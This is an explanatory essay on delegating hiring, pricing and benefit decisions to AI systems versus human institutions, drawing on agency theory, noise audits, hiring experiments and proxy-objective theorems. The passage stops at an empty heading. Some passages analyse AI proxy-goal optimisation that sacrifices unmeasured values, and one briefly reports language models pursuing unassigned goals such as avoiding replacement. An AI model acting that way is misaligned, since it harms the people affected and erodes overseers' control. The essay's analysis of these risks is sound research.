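# Delegating economic decisions to AI systems or to human institutions: what changes when the decision-maker is a machine

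## What it means to delegate an economic decision, and to whom

To delegate a decision is to give another party the authority to make it on one's behalf. Modern economies depend on delegation. Shareholders let managers run the company, managers let a personnel department recruit staff, and a legislature that promises support to disabled people lets an agency decide who qualifies. The principal is the person or body that hands over the authority, and the decision should serve the principal's aims. The delegate is whoever receives the authority. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", but computer scientists now use that word for a kind of AI system, so "delegate" is less confusing.

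Until recently, people delegated economic decisions to other people or to organisations, but they increasingly delegate them to software, some of which is AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Fewer firms delegate decisions to AI, since 66% of those using it did so only to augment tasks, which presumably leaves most of the decisions with a person.

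Three ordinary decisions show how much these arrangements vary. A company that runs a call centre must choose new staff from many applicants. Recruiters and team supervisors usually do this, but a model that scores applicants could do part or all of it. The owner of a chain of petrol stations, or of a few hundred flats, must set fuel prices or rents, and can leave that to local managers or to pricing software. A welfare agency must accept or refuse claims for benefits, and can use caseworkers who follow a rulebook or a program that applies the same rules. Job applicants can try another employer and drivers can try another petrol station, but a benefits claimant has only one agency to apply to.

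### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists their standard account of why delegation goes wrong. If the principal and the delegate each look after their own interests, the delegate will sometimes choose what the principal would not have chosen. Nobody can prevent this for free, and the cost has three parts:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

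Monitoring is what the principal spends on controlling the delegate's behaviour. Jensen and Meckling include budgets, pay schemes and operating rules in it, as well as inspection. Bonding is what the delegate spends to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or to ensure that the principal gets compensation if it does. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the delegate's decisions and the ones that would have served the principal best. When the call-centre company hires through a recruitment agency, the company might monitor the agency by checking each month how many recruits are still in the job, and the agency might offer a bond by promising to refund the fee for anyone who quits within three months. The residual loss would be the value to the company of the good applicants whom the agency passed over because they interviewed badly.

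A principal can usually reduce the residual loss by spending more on monitoring, but only up to a point. Dowding and Taylor (2024) apply the theory to algorithms in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, and observe that a principal who insists on perfect monitoring might as well do the job without a delegate. Delegating therefore normally involves some agency cost. Jensen and Meckling found such costs in universities, unions and government bureaus as well as in companies, and also in co-writing their own paper.

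The formula measures only what the *principal* loses, but the people with most at stake are often not principals. Dowding and Taylor call harms to people who had no say in whether or how anyone used an algorithm "algorithmic externalities", and they set those harms aside to study the user's own losses. In decisions about hiring, rents and benefits, the harms to outsiders are too large to set aside. Software that raises every tenant's rent to the highest level the market will bear may have an agency cost close to zero, because it does exactly what the landlord wants. But a public agency's aims, at least on paper, include treating claimants correctly, so a wrongful refusal is a loss to the principal as well as to the person refused.

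### Human delegates: the firm, the bureaucracy and the market

The human alternative to an AI system is seldom one person acting alone. Even a petrol station manager who sets the price by hand works for owners under a contract and competes with a rival across the road.

Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction in which contracts between owners, managers, workers, suppliers and customers meet. These contracts settle who may decide what. A firm that hires badly or charges too much does worse against its competitors, and owners who dislike the results can vote out the directors or sell their shares. Fama and Jensen (1983) add a further control, which they think explains why organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear the financial risk: some people propose and carry out decisions, and others approve and monitor them. For example, a recruiter draws up a shortlist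 and a department head approves it. None of these controls works perfectly. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with Adam Smith's complaint, from 1776, that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

A bureaucracy relies on other restraints. Officials apply rules fixed in advance, each within a defined role, and they keep a file on the case that a superior or a tribunal can later read. The person affected can appeal. Governments also often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their rules, because the state holds a monopoly over many important decisions. A benefit claimant whom the state treats badly, for example, cannot take the claim to a competitor and has to rely on appeal instead.

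In a market, nobody makes the decision as a whole. A government that lets fuel prices float leaves them to thousands of buyers and sellers, and drivers' freedom to go to another station limits what sellers can charge. The resulting prices also carry information about scarcity that no single participant has, which was Friedrich Hayek's argument for them. Leaving a decision to a market can still be called delegation, even though there is nobody to instruct or dismiss, because the choice between a market and an authority is a real one that firms make constantly. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm takes over an activity and runs it by command when using the market would cost more.

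### Machine delegates: fixed rules, predictive models and AI agents

Software with fixed rules is the oldest kind of machine delegate and probably still the most common. People write a rule and a program applies it, for example by rejecting any applicant without the required certificate or reducing a benefit by a set amount for each dollar earned. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, reported in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, suggests how widely such software is used. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include programs that allocate shifts, and many of the tools contain no AI.

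Fixed rules make decisions more consistent, but they have drawbacks. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes several. Programmers can mistranslate a policy, or fill the gaps in a vague one themselves and so make policy without being appointed to do it. A form also has room only for what its designers foresaw. In one system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer, an assessor entered "none" in a field about foot problems because the person was an amputee with no foot. A caseworker with any discretion would have seen that this entry defeated the purpose of the question.

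A predictive model turns data about a case into a score or forecast on which a decision is based. It learns its rule from examples. If the call-centre company trains a model on its recruiters' past choices, the model will reproduce those choices, including any prejudices, perhaps by using clues that no recruiter used. If the company trains it on which recruits stayed for a year, the result is a rule that nobody at the company wrote or followed. Barocas and his co-authors regard the second method as a radical departure from ordinary policymaking. Managers choose an outcome to predict, and the relative weight of experience and a pleasant telephone manner is calculated from the data instead of being argued over.

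An AI agent, usually built on a language model, carries out general instructions over several steps. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote a proposed instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do this, an agent has to find suppliers, set prices, write to customers and pay bills, and its principal specifies almost none of these steps. A petrol retailer could have an agent renegotiate deliveries as well as follow rivals' prices and change its own. Instructions, like contracts, never cover everything, and Hadfield and Koh conclude that one cannot be sure what such an agent is optimising.

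Dowding and Taylor keep most of Jensen and Meckling's account, with amendments, when the delegate is an AI system. They argue that current algorithms have no interests or preferences in the sense that people do, so the mechanic who invents a repair to pad the bill has no exact counterpart. An algorithm's decisions can still diverge from what the principal wants, either because a designer put commercial interests ahead of the user's or because of an unintended bias. The practical difference is in the remedies, since a bonus or the threat of dismissal does not affect a scoring model. The nearest equivalent is the reward that developers use in training, which the employer or agency that buys the system generally does not control. The vendor also takes over bonding, by offering a warranty or an indemnity.

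Monitoring can become easier or harder when the decision-maker is a machine. An auditor can inspect a program's code and data but not a recruiter's thoughts, and for a simple rule-based program this may remove the problem of secrecy altogether. Dowding and Taylor think inspection achieves much less for a large machine-learning model, since even experts cannot follow how its calculations produce the result. Hadfield and Koh are even warier of simply relabelling economists' models of people to describe AI agents. They say that there is too little evidence on how AI agents behave, that the systems change quickly, and that small differences from human behaviour may grow large when many agents deal with one another.

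### Comparing real alternatives

Every delegate has drawbacks, so proof that one makes mistakes does little to show whether we should use it. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) objected to economists calling an existing institution inefficient because it fell short of an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach" and argued that the relevant choice is between arrangements that could actually exist. An ideal is still useful as a standard if we compare every practical option with it and choose the one that comes closest.

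Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was prone to three fallacies, and both admirers and critics of AI commit them. The first is that the grass is always greener. A vendor commits it by comparing a tired, prejudiced interviewer with a model whose faults nobody has yet had time to find, and a critic does so by comparing a biased model with an ideal interviewer rarely found in practice. The second is the fallacy of the free lunch, which an agency commits when it counts the salaries that software will save and forgets the cost of auditing it. The third, that people could be different, underlies any plan that depends on a reviewer reading the four-hundredth recommendation of the week as carefully as the first.

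A proper comparison adds the other costs of delegating to the losses from poor choices, as some invented figures show. Suppose poor choices by its supervisors cost the call-centre company $60,000 a year, and checking on the supervisors costs another $20,000. A model would cut the loss from poor choices to $30,000, but testing it and handling complaints would cost $40,000, and the vendor would charge another $15,000 for a warranty. The model would make better decisions but still be the worse delegate, because it would cost $85,000 in total, compared with $80,000 for the supervisors. A fall of more than $5,000 in the cost of testing would reverse the result. Neither total includes the losses to applicants whom the company wrongly turned away.

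This way of reasoning has a weakness, because the answer depends on who draws up the list of options. A model may outperform supervisors as they now work but do worse than the same supervisors given a fixed set of questions and a scoring sheet. The proposed option must also be described as realistically as the existing one. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), a commentary on the essay, points out that real policies, unlike those in an economic model, are enacted by self-interested legislators and carried out by self-interested regulators. An AI system likewise comes through a procurement office and a vendor with a sales target, so the comparison should use the system that results from that process.

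Organisations rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions decisions to one person's unaided judgment. They use formal procedures and give several people set roles, partly because individuals are inconsistent and hard to read. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore reject the common defence that a predictive model deserves no special suspicion because people are black boxes too, and often more biased. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom they quote, argues that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because nobody can see into an official's head. Human opacity therefore doesn't excuse an opaque model. If the model replaces the whole procedure, it has to match the procedure's protections as well as the individual's accuracy.

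The chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. A decision can be arbitrary because similar cases get different answers, or because it follows a rule that has no good justification, even if someone applies it consistently. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. Software is very effective at reducing inconsistency, but it doesn't protect people from a bad rule, and it may remove the caseworker or hearing through which a claimant could have shown that the rule was bad.

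The comparison with bureaucracy fits benefit claims well. It fits hiring at the call centre less well, at least where a supervisor skims forty applications over lunch and is not accountable for the result. Outside areas such as discrimination law, private employers are often free to decide for poor reasons or none, so a model there may replace very little procedure. For fuel prices, procedure hardly matters, and the relevant comparison is of competition between sellers. Demsetz's rule applies to bureaucracies too, so the benchmark is the agency as it actually runs, including its backlog. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study the chapter also reports, found housing authorities that ranked veterans above households with severe rent burdens, though helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of the assistance. The authorities rarely stated their reasons when deliberating.

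### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what changes when the delegate is a machine. Some hold that nothing fundamental changes, because firms and agencies are already artificial decision-makers, a parallel the philosopher Christian List has drawn, and the contracts, audits and courts that restrain them can also restrain software.

Others think scale and speed make a difference of degree that is large enough to matter. A faulty model can spoil hiring on the same day for every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced supervisor spoils it at one site. Pricing programs can also react to one another faster than any manager could notice.

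The most demanding position is that when no person makes the decision, people lose somebody who can listen to a circumstance the rules did not foresee, give their own reasons and take the blame for a wrong answer. On this view the loss is one of kind, and a more accurate model does not make up for it because people are owed more than accuracy.

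## Measuring how well people make the decision now

An organisation can't tell whether a machine would decide better than its people unless it knows how well they decide now, and organisations often know less about this than they think. A call-centre company can count how many recruits left last year, but it probably doesn't know whether two of its supervisors would have picked the same applicants, or how the applicants they rejected would have done. Checking whether supervisors agree is fairly easy, but finding out how rejected applicants would have done is harder, and most of the research designs below are meant for that.

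### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error. Loan officers who tend to expect bigger losses than borrowers actually cause are biased, even if some of them are too optimistic about a particular borrower. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. If we measure noise as the standard deviation of the decisions, meaning their typical distance from their own average, there is an exact relation between the two:

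mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is because each officer's error is the average error plus that officer's deviation from the average. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the products cancel across the officers and only the two squares remain.

Suppose several loan officers estimate the loss on the same application, as a percentage of the loan. Their estimates are 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so their mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A model that is 3 points too high every time has a mean squared error of 3² = 9. The model is more biased than the officers, but its mean squared error is less than half theirs. Its error is also easier to correct, since a lender that discovers the bias can remove the error entirely by subtracting 3 from every estimate. Subtracting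 2 from the officers' estimates would still leave a mean squared error of 16.

The lender could also have four officers judge each application independently and average their estimates. The standard deviation would then halve to 2 and the error would fall to 4 + 4 = 8, slightly better than the uncorrected model. Four officers cost more than one, but Demsetz's rule about comparing real alternatives requires the lender to consider them.

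A real scoring model's bias varies from case to case. Even if the model always gives the same answer for the same file, and so has no noise, it can overestimate one borrower's losses and underestimate another's. The lender should therefore square the bias for each case before averaging, or errors in opposite directions will cancel out and the model will look better than it is. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so a buyer should test them for noise as well.

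An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same files to several people, who work separately, and comparing their results. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe such a noise audit at an insurance company in their book *Noise*. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, 48 underwriters priced a series of cases, and one might set an annual premium of $9,500 where another set $16,700. Those two premiums differ by 55% of their average. The median difference in the audit was also 55%, according to a review of the book, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Claims adjusters who assessed identical claims differed by 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

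These errors don't cancel out financially, because an underwriter who quotes too low wins unprofitable business and one who quotes too high loses the customer to a competitor. One executive estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Hiring is noisy too. strategy+business gives a probability of only 62 to 65% that two interviewers who meet the same candidate will rate them similarly. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish several sources of such disagreement. Some supervisors are harsher than others with everybody (level noise), and supervisors who are equally harsh on average may still disagree about particular applicants (pattern noise). A supervisor may also rate the same applicant differently on a different day (occasion noise). A company can correct for level noise by adjusting the scores of a supervisor who is always harsh, but that adjustment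 doesn't reduce pattern or occasion noise.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A noise audit won't detect an error that all the decision-makers share. Measuring bias requires knowing the outcomes, and hiring and lending records contain only some of them. An employer learns how long people stay only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is called the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions selected whose outcomes appear in the data.

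Suppose 100 applicants to the call centre have long gaps in their work history. Supervisors hire the ten who impress them most in person, and eight of those stay for a year. A model trained on the company's records will predict that 80% of applicants with gaps stay. If only 36 of the other 90 would have stayed, the true figure is 44%. The supervisors noticed something in the interviews that isn't in the records, so if the company hired using the model alone, fewer recruits would stay than the model predicted. Missing outcomes can also hide human mistakes. If supervisors wrongly reject every applicant over fifty, the records contain no older recruit who did well. Similarly, a welfare agency that judges its caseworkers by the results of appeals learns nothing about wrongly refused claimants who never appealed.

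The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random. A lender that approves a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse will learn whether those borrowers repay, though it will make some bad loans. Where the losses would be too great, researchers can compare branches that adopted a new procedure at different times, or officials who happen to receive similar cases but tend to decide them differently.

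Researchers can also fix the set of applicants and vary only what recruiters see. In the first experiment in *Better Together* (2025), they advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an interview with an AI system. One group of recruiters then saw each applicant's résumé and a score for it, while another group also saw a report on the AI interview. This isolates the effect of the report, but only among the 1,108 applicants who completed the interview.

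*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Their recruiters relied on interviews and résumés until a vendor supplied a test, an online questionnaire that an algorithm turned into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the scores but did not require it. To estimate the test's effect, the study uses the fact that sites introduced it at different times. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, two-thirds of them made before the test was introduced. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer when counting only workers who had already left. Longer stays matter to these firms because the median worker stays for 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

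The researchers then asked whether recruiters who overruled the scores had good reasons. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one, and divided the total by the maximum possible for that group of applicants. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had overruled the scores only when they had better information, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose recruiters rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters often did (the 90th).

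Some of the missing outcomes were observable, because firms sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired that person in a later month. Green applicants who had to wait stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red applicants whom recruiters had hired ahead of them, and 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the second estimate is imprecise.

The recruiters were not randomly assigned. The data also omit job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The result still holds when the analysis is limited to groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. It may not extend to skilled work, where a manager's impressions could be more useful. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they also had little chance to learn from their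 mistakes.

### Replacing the interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) did assign applicants at random. They worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, mostly for large American and European companies, and about 70,000 applicants took part. The 2025 version of the paper gives the details. The firm assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

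Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports an 18% increase both in job starts and in staying for at least a month. The 2026 version of the experiment also reports that the people hired were no less productive. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted a higher offer rate with AI interviews, and 61% had expected the interviews to be worse.

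Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to noise in human interviews. Recruiters cover different ground, so some of the apparent difference between applicants comes from differences between interviewers. The AI system was more consistent but still responded to what each applicant said. Coverage improved only modestly, with 42% of AI interviews meeting the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of human ones.

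The groups also differed in that recruiters who interviewed an applicant judged their own interview, whereas recruiters in the AI group judged an interview the AI had conducted. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave them higher marks, but they relied less on those marks and more on the language test when deciding. Part of the gain may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge. The experiment can't rule this out, and a firm could separate the two roles without AI by using two recruiters.

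The experiment also does not test whether an AI system should decide whom to hire, because people made that decision in every group. It covers one recruitment firm and one kind of job in one country, and it follows recruits for only a short time. In the AI interviews, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7% of interviews. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study, although the firm had no role in the analysis.

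### Discrimination by employers and by models

Researchers can measure discrimination without knowing how anyone would have performed in the job if the applicants are identical in everything relevant. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that a single prejudiced manager could not distort the result. Each job was to receive four pairs of applications, with one in each pair under a distinctively Black name and the other under a distinctively white one. The researchers chose the other details at random and waited 30 days to see whom the employer contacted.

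Employers contacted 24% of the applicants overall. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. But the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about 5% of those identifications to be wrong. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), Kline, Rose and Walters graded 97 of the employers. The average racial gap was 24% at companies with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best.

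The average is even more misleading for sex. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A national average is therefore a poor baseline for any particular employer. A model with a racial gap of 10% would narrow the gap at the worst companies and widen it at the best. Gaps were much smaller at companies that seemed to run recruitment centrally, judging by how often their calls came from the same phone number, so centralising human recruitment is another option to compare with the model.

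The measured gaps reflect the whole hiring process, so software may account for part of them. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination differed little between companies that used different vendors for their hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms do not explain why some companies discriminate more than others.

An auditor could run the same test on a language model by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the name. This would cost far less than applying to real employers, and the auditor could repeat it for every job the employer advertises. The auditor should use the employer's real instructions and the real mix of applicants, because a model that treats names equally in a simple exercise may not do so when it has to choose the best five of 200 applicants.

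A single overall figure can hide bias in hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises an audit of a partly automated public employment service that Galdón-Clavell published in 2026. The audit covers about 497,000 records, each matching a candidate to a vacancy, across seven stages of the process. The overall results looked equal between groups, but there were disparities at particular salary levels and ages, and for people who belonged to more than one group. For example, a system could treat women and older people well on average but still treat older women badly. Because the records date from 2017 to 2022, the audit is better evidence about how to look for bias than about how much bias today's language models have.

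In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions*, Rangel and Zanoni compared human recruiters' decisions about which applicants to refer with those of teams of AI recruiters, built on language models and told to impersonate the human recruiters' traits. The two sets of decisions followed different patterns. Impersonation brought the spread of the AI decisions closer to that of the human decisions but did not fully reproduce it. An employer therefore can't assume that a language model has the same biases as its recruiters, even if the model is told to imitate them, and can't use the model as a substitute for measuring the recruiters.

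Among applicants who answered a survey in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 3.30% of those interviewed by an AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. This is encouraging, but only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, and people can't easily tell whether an interviewer treated them worse than other applicants. The figures also describe how applicants felt about the interview, not the hiring decision, which recruiters still made.

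### What accuracy leaves out

A model can predict an outcome well and still be a poor delegate if that outcome is the wrong one to predict. Hoffman and colleagues measured success mainly by how long recruits stayed. For some firms they also had output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled, which was much the same for green, yellow and red recruits. The test helped firms find people who would stay, which saves on training, but not people who would work faster. Staying is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because people with few other job offers tend to stay too.

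Supervisors' ratings are a doubtful target for a model to predict. strategy+business reports that 70 to 80% of the variation in performance appraisals has nothing to do with performance. If supervisors' errors are random, a model trained on thousands of ratings will average most of them out. But if supervisors consistently underrate people with a certain accent, a model that does the same will look accurate when its predictions are compared with their ratings.

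Accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Mean squared error treats an estimate 3 points too high the same as one 3 points too low, but the first may deny a borrower a loan and the second costs the lender money. Suppose the lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with an estimated loss above 10%, and a borrower's true expected loss is 8%. The uncorrected model estimates the loss at 11%, so a lender using it refuses every such borrower. The officers' estimates average 10%, so about half of them would approve the loan. The model has less than half the officers' error but is worse for this borrower, who may also be refused elsewhere if other lenders use the same model.

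The party that chooses the model also sees some errors more easily than others. An employer can see which recruits turned out badly but not which rejected applicants would have done well, so if it adjusts the model in response to visible mistakes, it will tend to make it too strict. Counting wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for each group of applicants at least makes the choice of model deliberate.

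A gain in accuracy can still leave some people worse off. When applicants in the interview experiment could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model of hiring that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on these results. In the model, a firm that treats an applicant's choice of interviewer as evidence of ability selects better workers, but weaker applicants do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random. A private employer may regard that as the purpose of screening, but a public employment service that exists partly to help weaker applicants into work would have to count it as a loss.

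## Stating the aim when instructions are incomplete or dishonest

Choosing which outcome a model should predict is one case of the general problem of telling a delegate what to do. Instructions can leave out things the principal cares about, or the principal can want something dishonest. Both problems are older than computers, and employers have always relied partly on the delegate's own judgment to deal with them. A good employee does sensible things that nobody asked for and sometimes refuses an instruction. How far machines do either is an empirical question, and the answer has changed with language models.

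### Why no contract or objective covers every case

A complete contract would specify what the delegate receives for every possible action in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) collects economists' reasons why such contracts are rare. The parties can't foresee everything, and drafting terms for what they do foresee takes time and money. A court can't enforce a term about something it can't check, such as whether a receptionist was friendly. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Developers have much the same difficulties when they write a machine's objective, except that the obstacle may be a result they don't know how to teach the machine instead of one that can't be verified.

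The owner of a chain of petrol stations might tell a manager, or a pricing program, to maximise the profit on fuel. The instruction doesn't cover a hurricane evacuation, when drivers would pay far more than usual. A manager would probably guess that the owner doesn't want the bad publicity from tripling the price, but a conventional pricing program has only the instruction to go on.

Targets can still work well when the principal wants only what is measured. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a miner is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner works hard and the expected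 profit rises to about $1,433.

Most jobs have parts that are hard to measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay for such a job. Effort spent on one part leaves less for the others, so a bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. They concluded that an employer may do better with a weaker bonus than the measurements would allow, or with no bonus at all. For example, if a school pays teachers strictly by test scores, lessons may become duller even as scores rise.

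A fixed wage works only if people will put some effort into every part of the job without extra pay, and Holmström and Milgrom assume they will, up to a point. A pricing program has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because without an objective it has no basis for choosing one price over another.

### An example with speed and care

Suppose a call-centre worker has 10 units of effort a day to divide between speed, s, and care, c:

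s + c = 10

The company values the result at √s + √c, so each extra unit of speed (s) or care (c) adds less value than the one before. The best split is therefore 5 units of each, which is worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47.

The company can time calls but can't measure care, so it sets a target for speed alone. A delegate that pursues only this target puts all 10 units into speed, for a result worth √10 + √0 = 3.16. The delegate has done exactly what the target required, but the company has lost almost 30% of the value it could have had.

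Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the principal values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's proxy objective includes only some of them. The proxy objective rises with each attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine raises the proxy objective as high as possible, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

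Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. In the call-centre example, care falls to zero. If any care were left, the machine could trade a little of it for speed and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is more alarming. Under two further conditions, the principal's value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine optimises it. The first condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. The call-centre company avoids this outcome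 because care can't fall below zero and a day without care does only limited harm. A firm that saved time by skipping safety checks, then maintenance, then tax returns could lose much more.

The theorem concerns where optimisation ends, but a bad objective can improve results for some time before that. If the worker starts with 2 units of speed and 8 of care, the result is worth 4.24. A speed target raises that value until the split is 5 and 5, then lowers it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a hypothetical system that recommends online content. A company that tests a delegate for a month and sees every figure rise may therefore have stopped the test before results began to worsen.

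They consider two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave everything its objective doesn't mention unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody could list those things to begin with. The second is for the principal to revise the objective at regular intervals, for example by switching the target from speed to care once care becomes the scarcer of the two. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to keep up. If the machine might be wasteful, the only way to guarantee against a loss in their model is to switch it off at once.

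### What fills the gaps for people

Incomplete instructions must be less dangerous when given to people than they are in this theorem, or hardly anyone could employ anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A worker paid by the box walks round the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either.

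The worker does so because law, social norms and conscience add unwritten terms to the contract. A court might make the worker pay for the vase, the employer might dismiss the worker or warn other employers, and colleagues would complain. The worker would probably also feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine doesn't get these unwritten terms by default, and that better drafting of its objective won't supply them all.

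A list of rules won't supply them either, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical supplies that an injured person needs immediately, most people would forgive a broken vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to the people the supplies were for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that treat this as a reason against taking them, which would work roughly as guilt does in a person.

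In the call-centre example, even a crude norm can recover most of the value lost to a bad target. Suppose the target is still speed alone, but custom requires at least 2 units of care because decent people don't hang up on a caller in tears. The delegate then chooses 8 units of speed and 2 of care, for a value of √8 + √2 = 4.24. This recovers over four-fifths of the loss without anyone correcting the target. A minimum of just 1 unit would give √9 + √1 = 4 and still recover nearly two-thirds, because the first units of care add the most value.

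Researchers disagree about what this implies for the theory of delegation. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, assumes, like Dowding and Taylor, that machines have no interests of their own. LaCroix argues that an incomplete objective can be enough to cause trouble with a machine, whereas conflicting interests between people cause trouble only when the principal cannot observe everything and so cannot write a contract that corrects for them. Rauba and colleagues point instead to experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as avoiding replacement, and conclude that the economics of self-interested workers applies to machines too. The disagreement affects what a principal should do, because a gap in the objective calls for a better objective, while a hidden goal calls for screening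 and monitoring.

### A human failure: Wells Fargo

Law and conscience don't always protect people from a bad target. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by the number of products each customer held. It set sales goals, and managers pressed branch staff hard to meet them. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, announced that staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice. It agreed to pay $185 million in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

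In the example, the care that the target left out was getting customers' consent. Every employee knew that opening an account in someone's name without asking was wrong, and it was also illegal. Under enough pressure to meet the target, thousands of them still fell short of this customary minimum.

The bank had also mistaken a means for an end, since it wanted extra accounts only as a sign that customers would stay. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about this mistake. The proxy objective there is correct except that it adds a small reward for an intermediate step to the large reward for the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the step 5, and that reaching the goal returns the machine to an ordinary state where it earns nothing for 50 turns. Going for the goal then earns about 2 points a turn, while waiting at the intermediate step earns 5. A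 machine that maximises its average score will therefore never go on to the goal.

Wells Fargo shows that proxy objectives can be dangerous in human institutions as well as in machines. But the bank needed years of pressure on staff who feared for their jobs to get this behaviour, while an optimising program would need only the target.

### How far language models supply the missing norms

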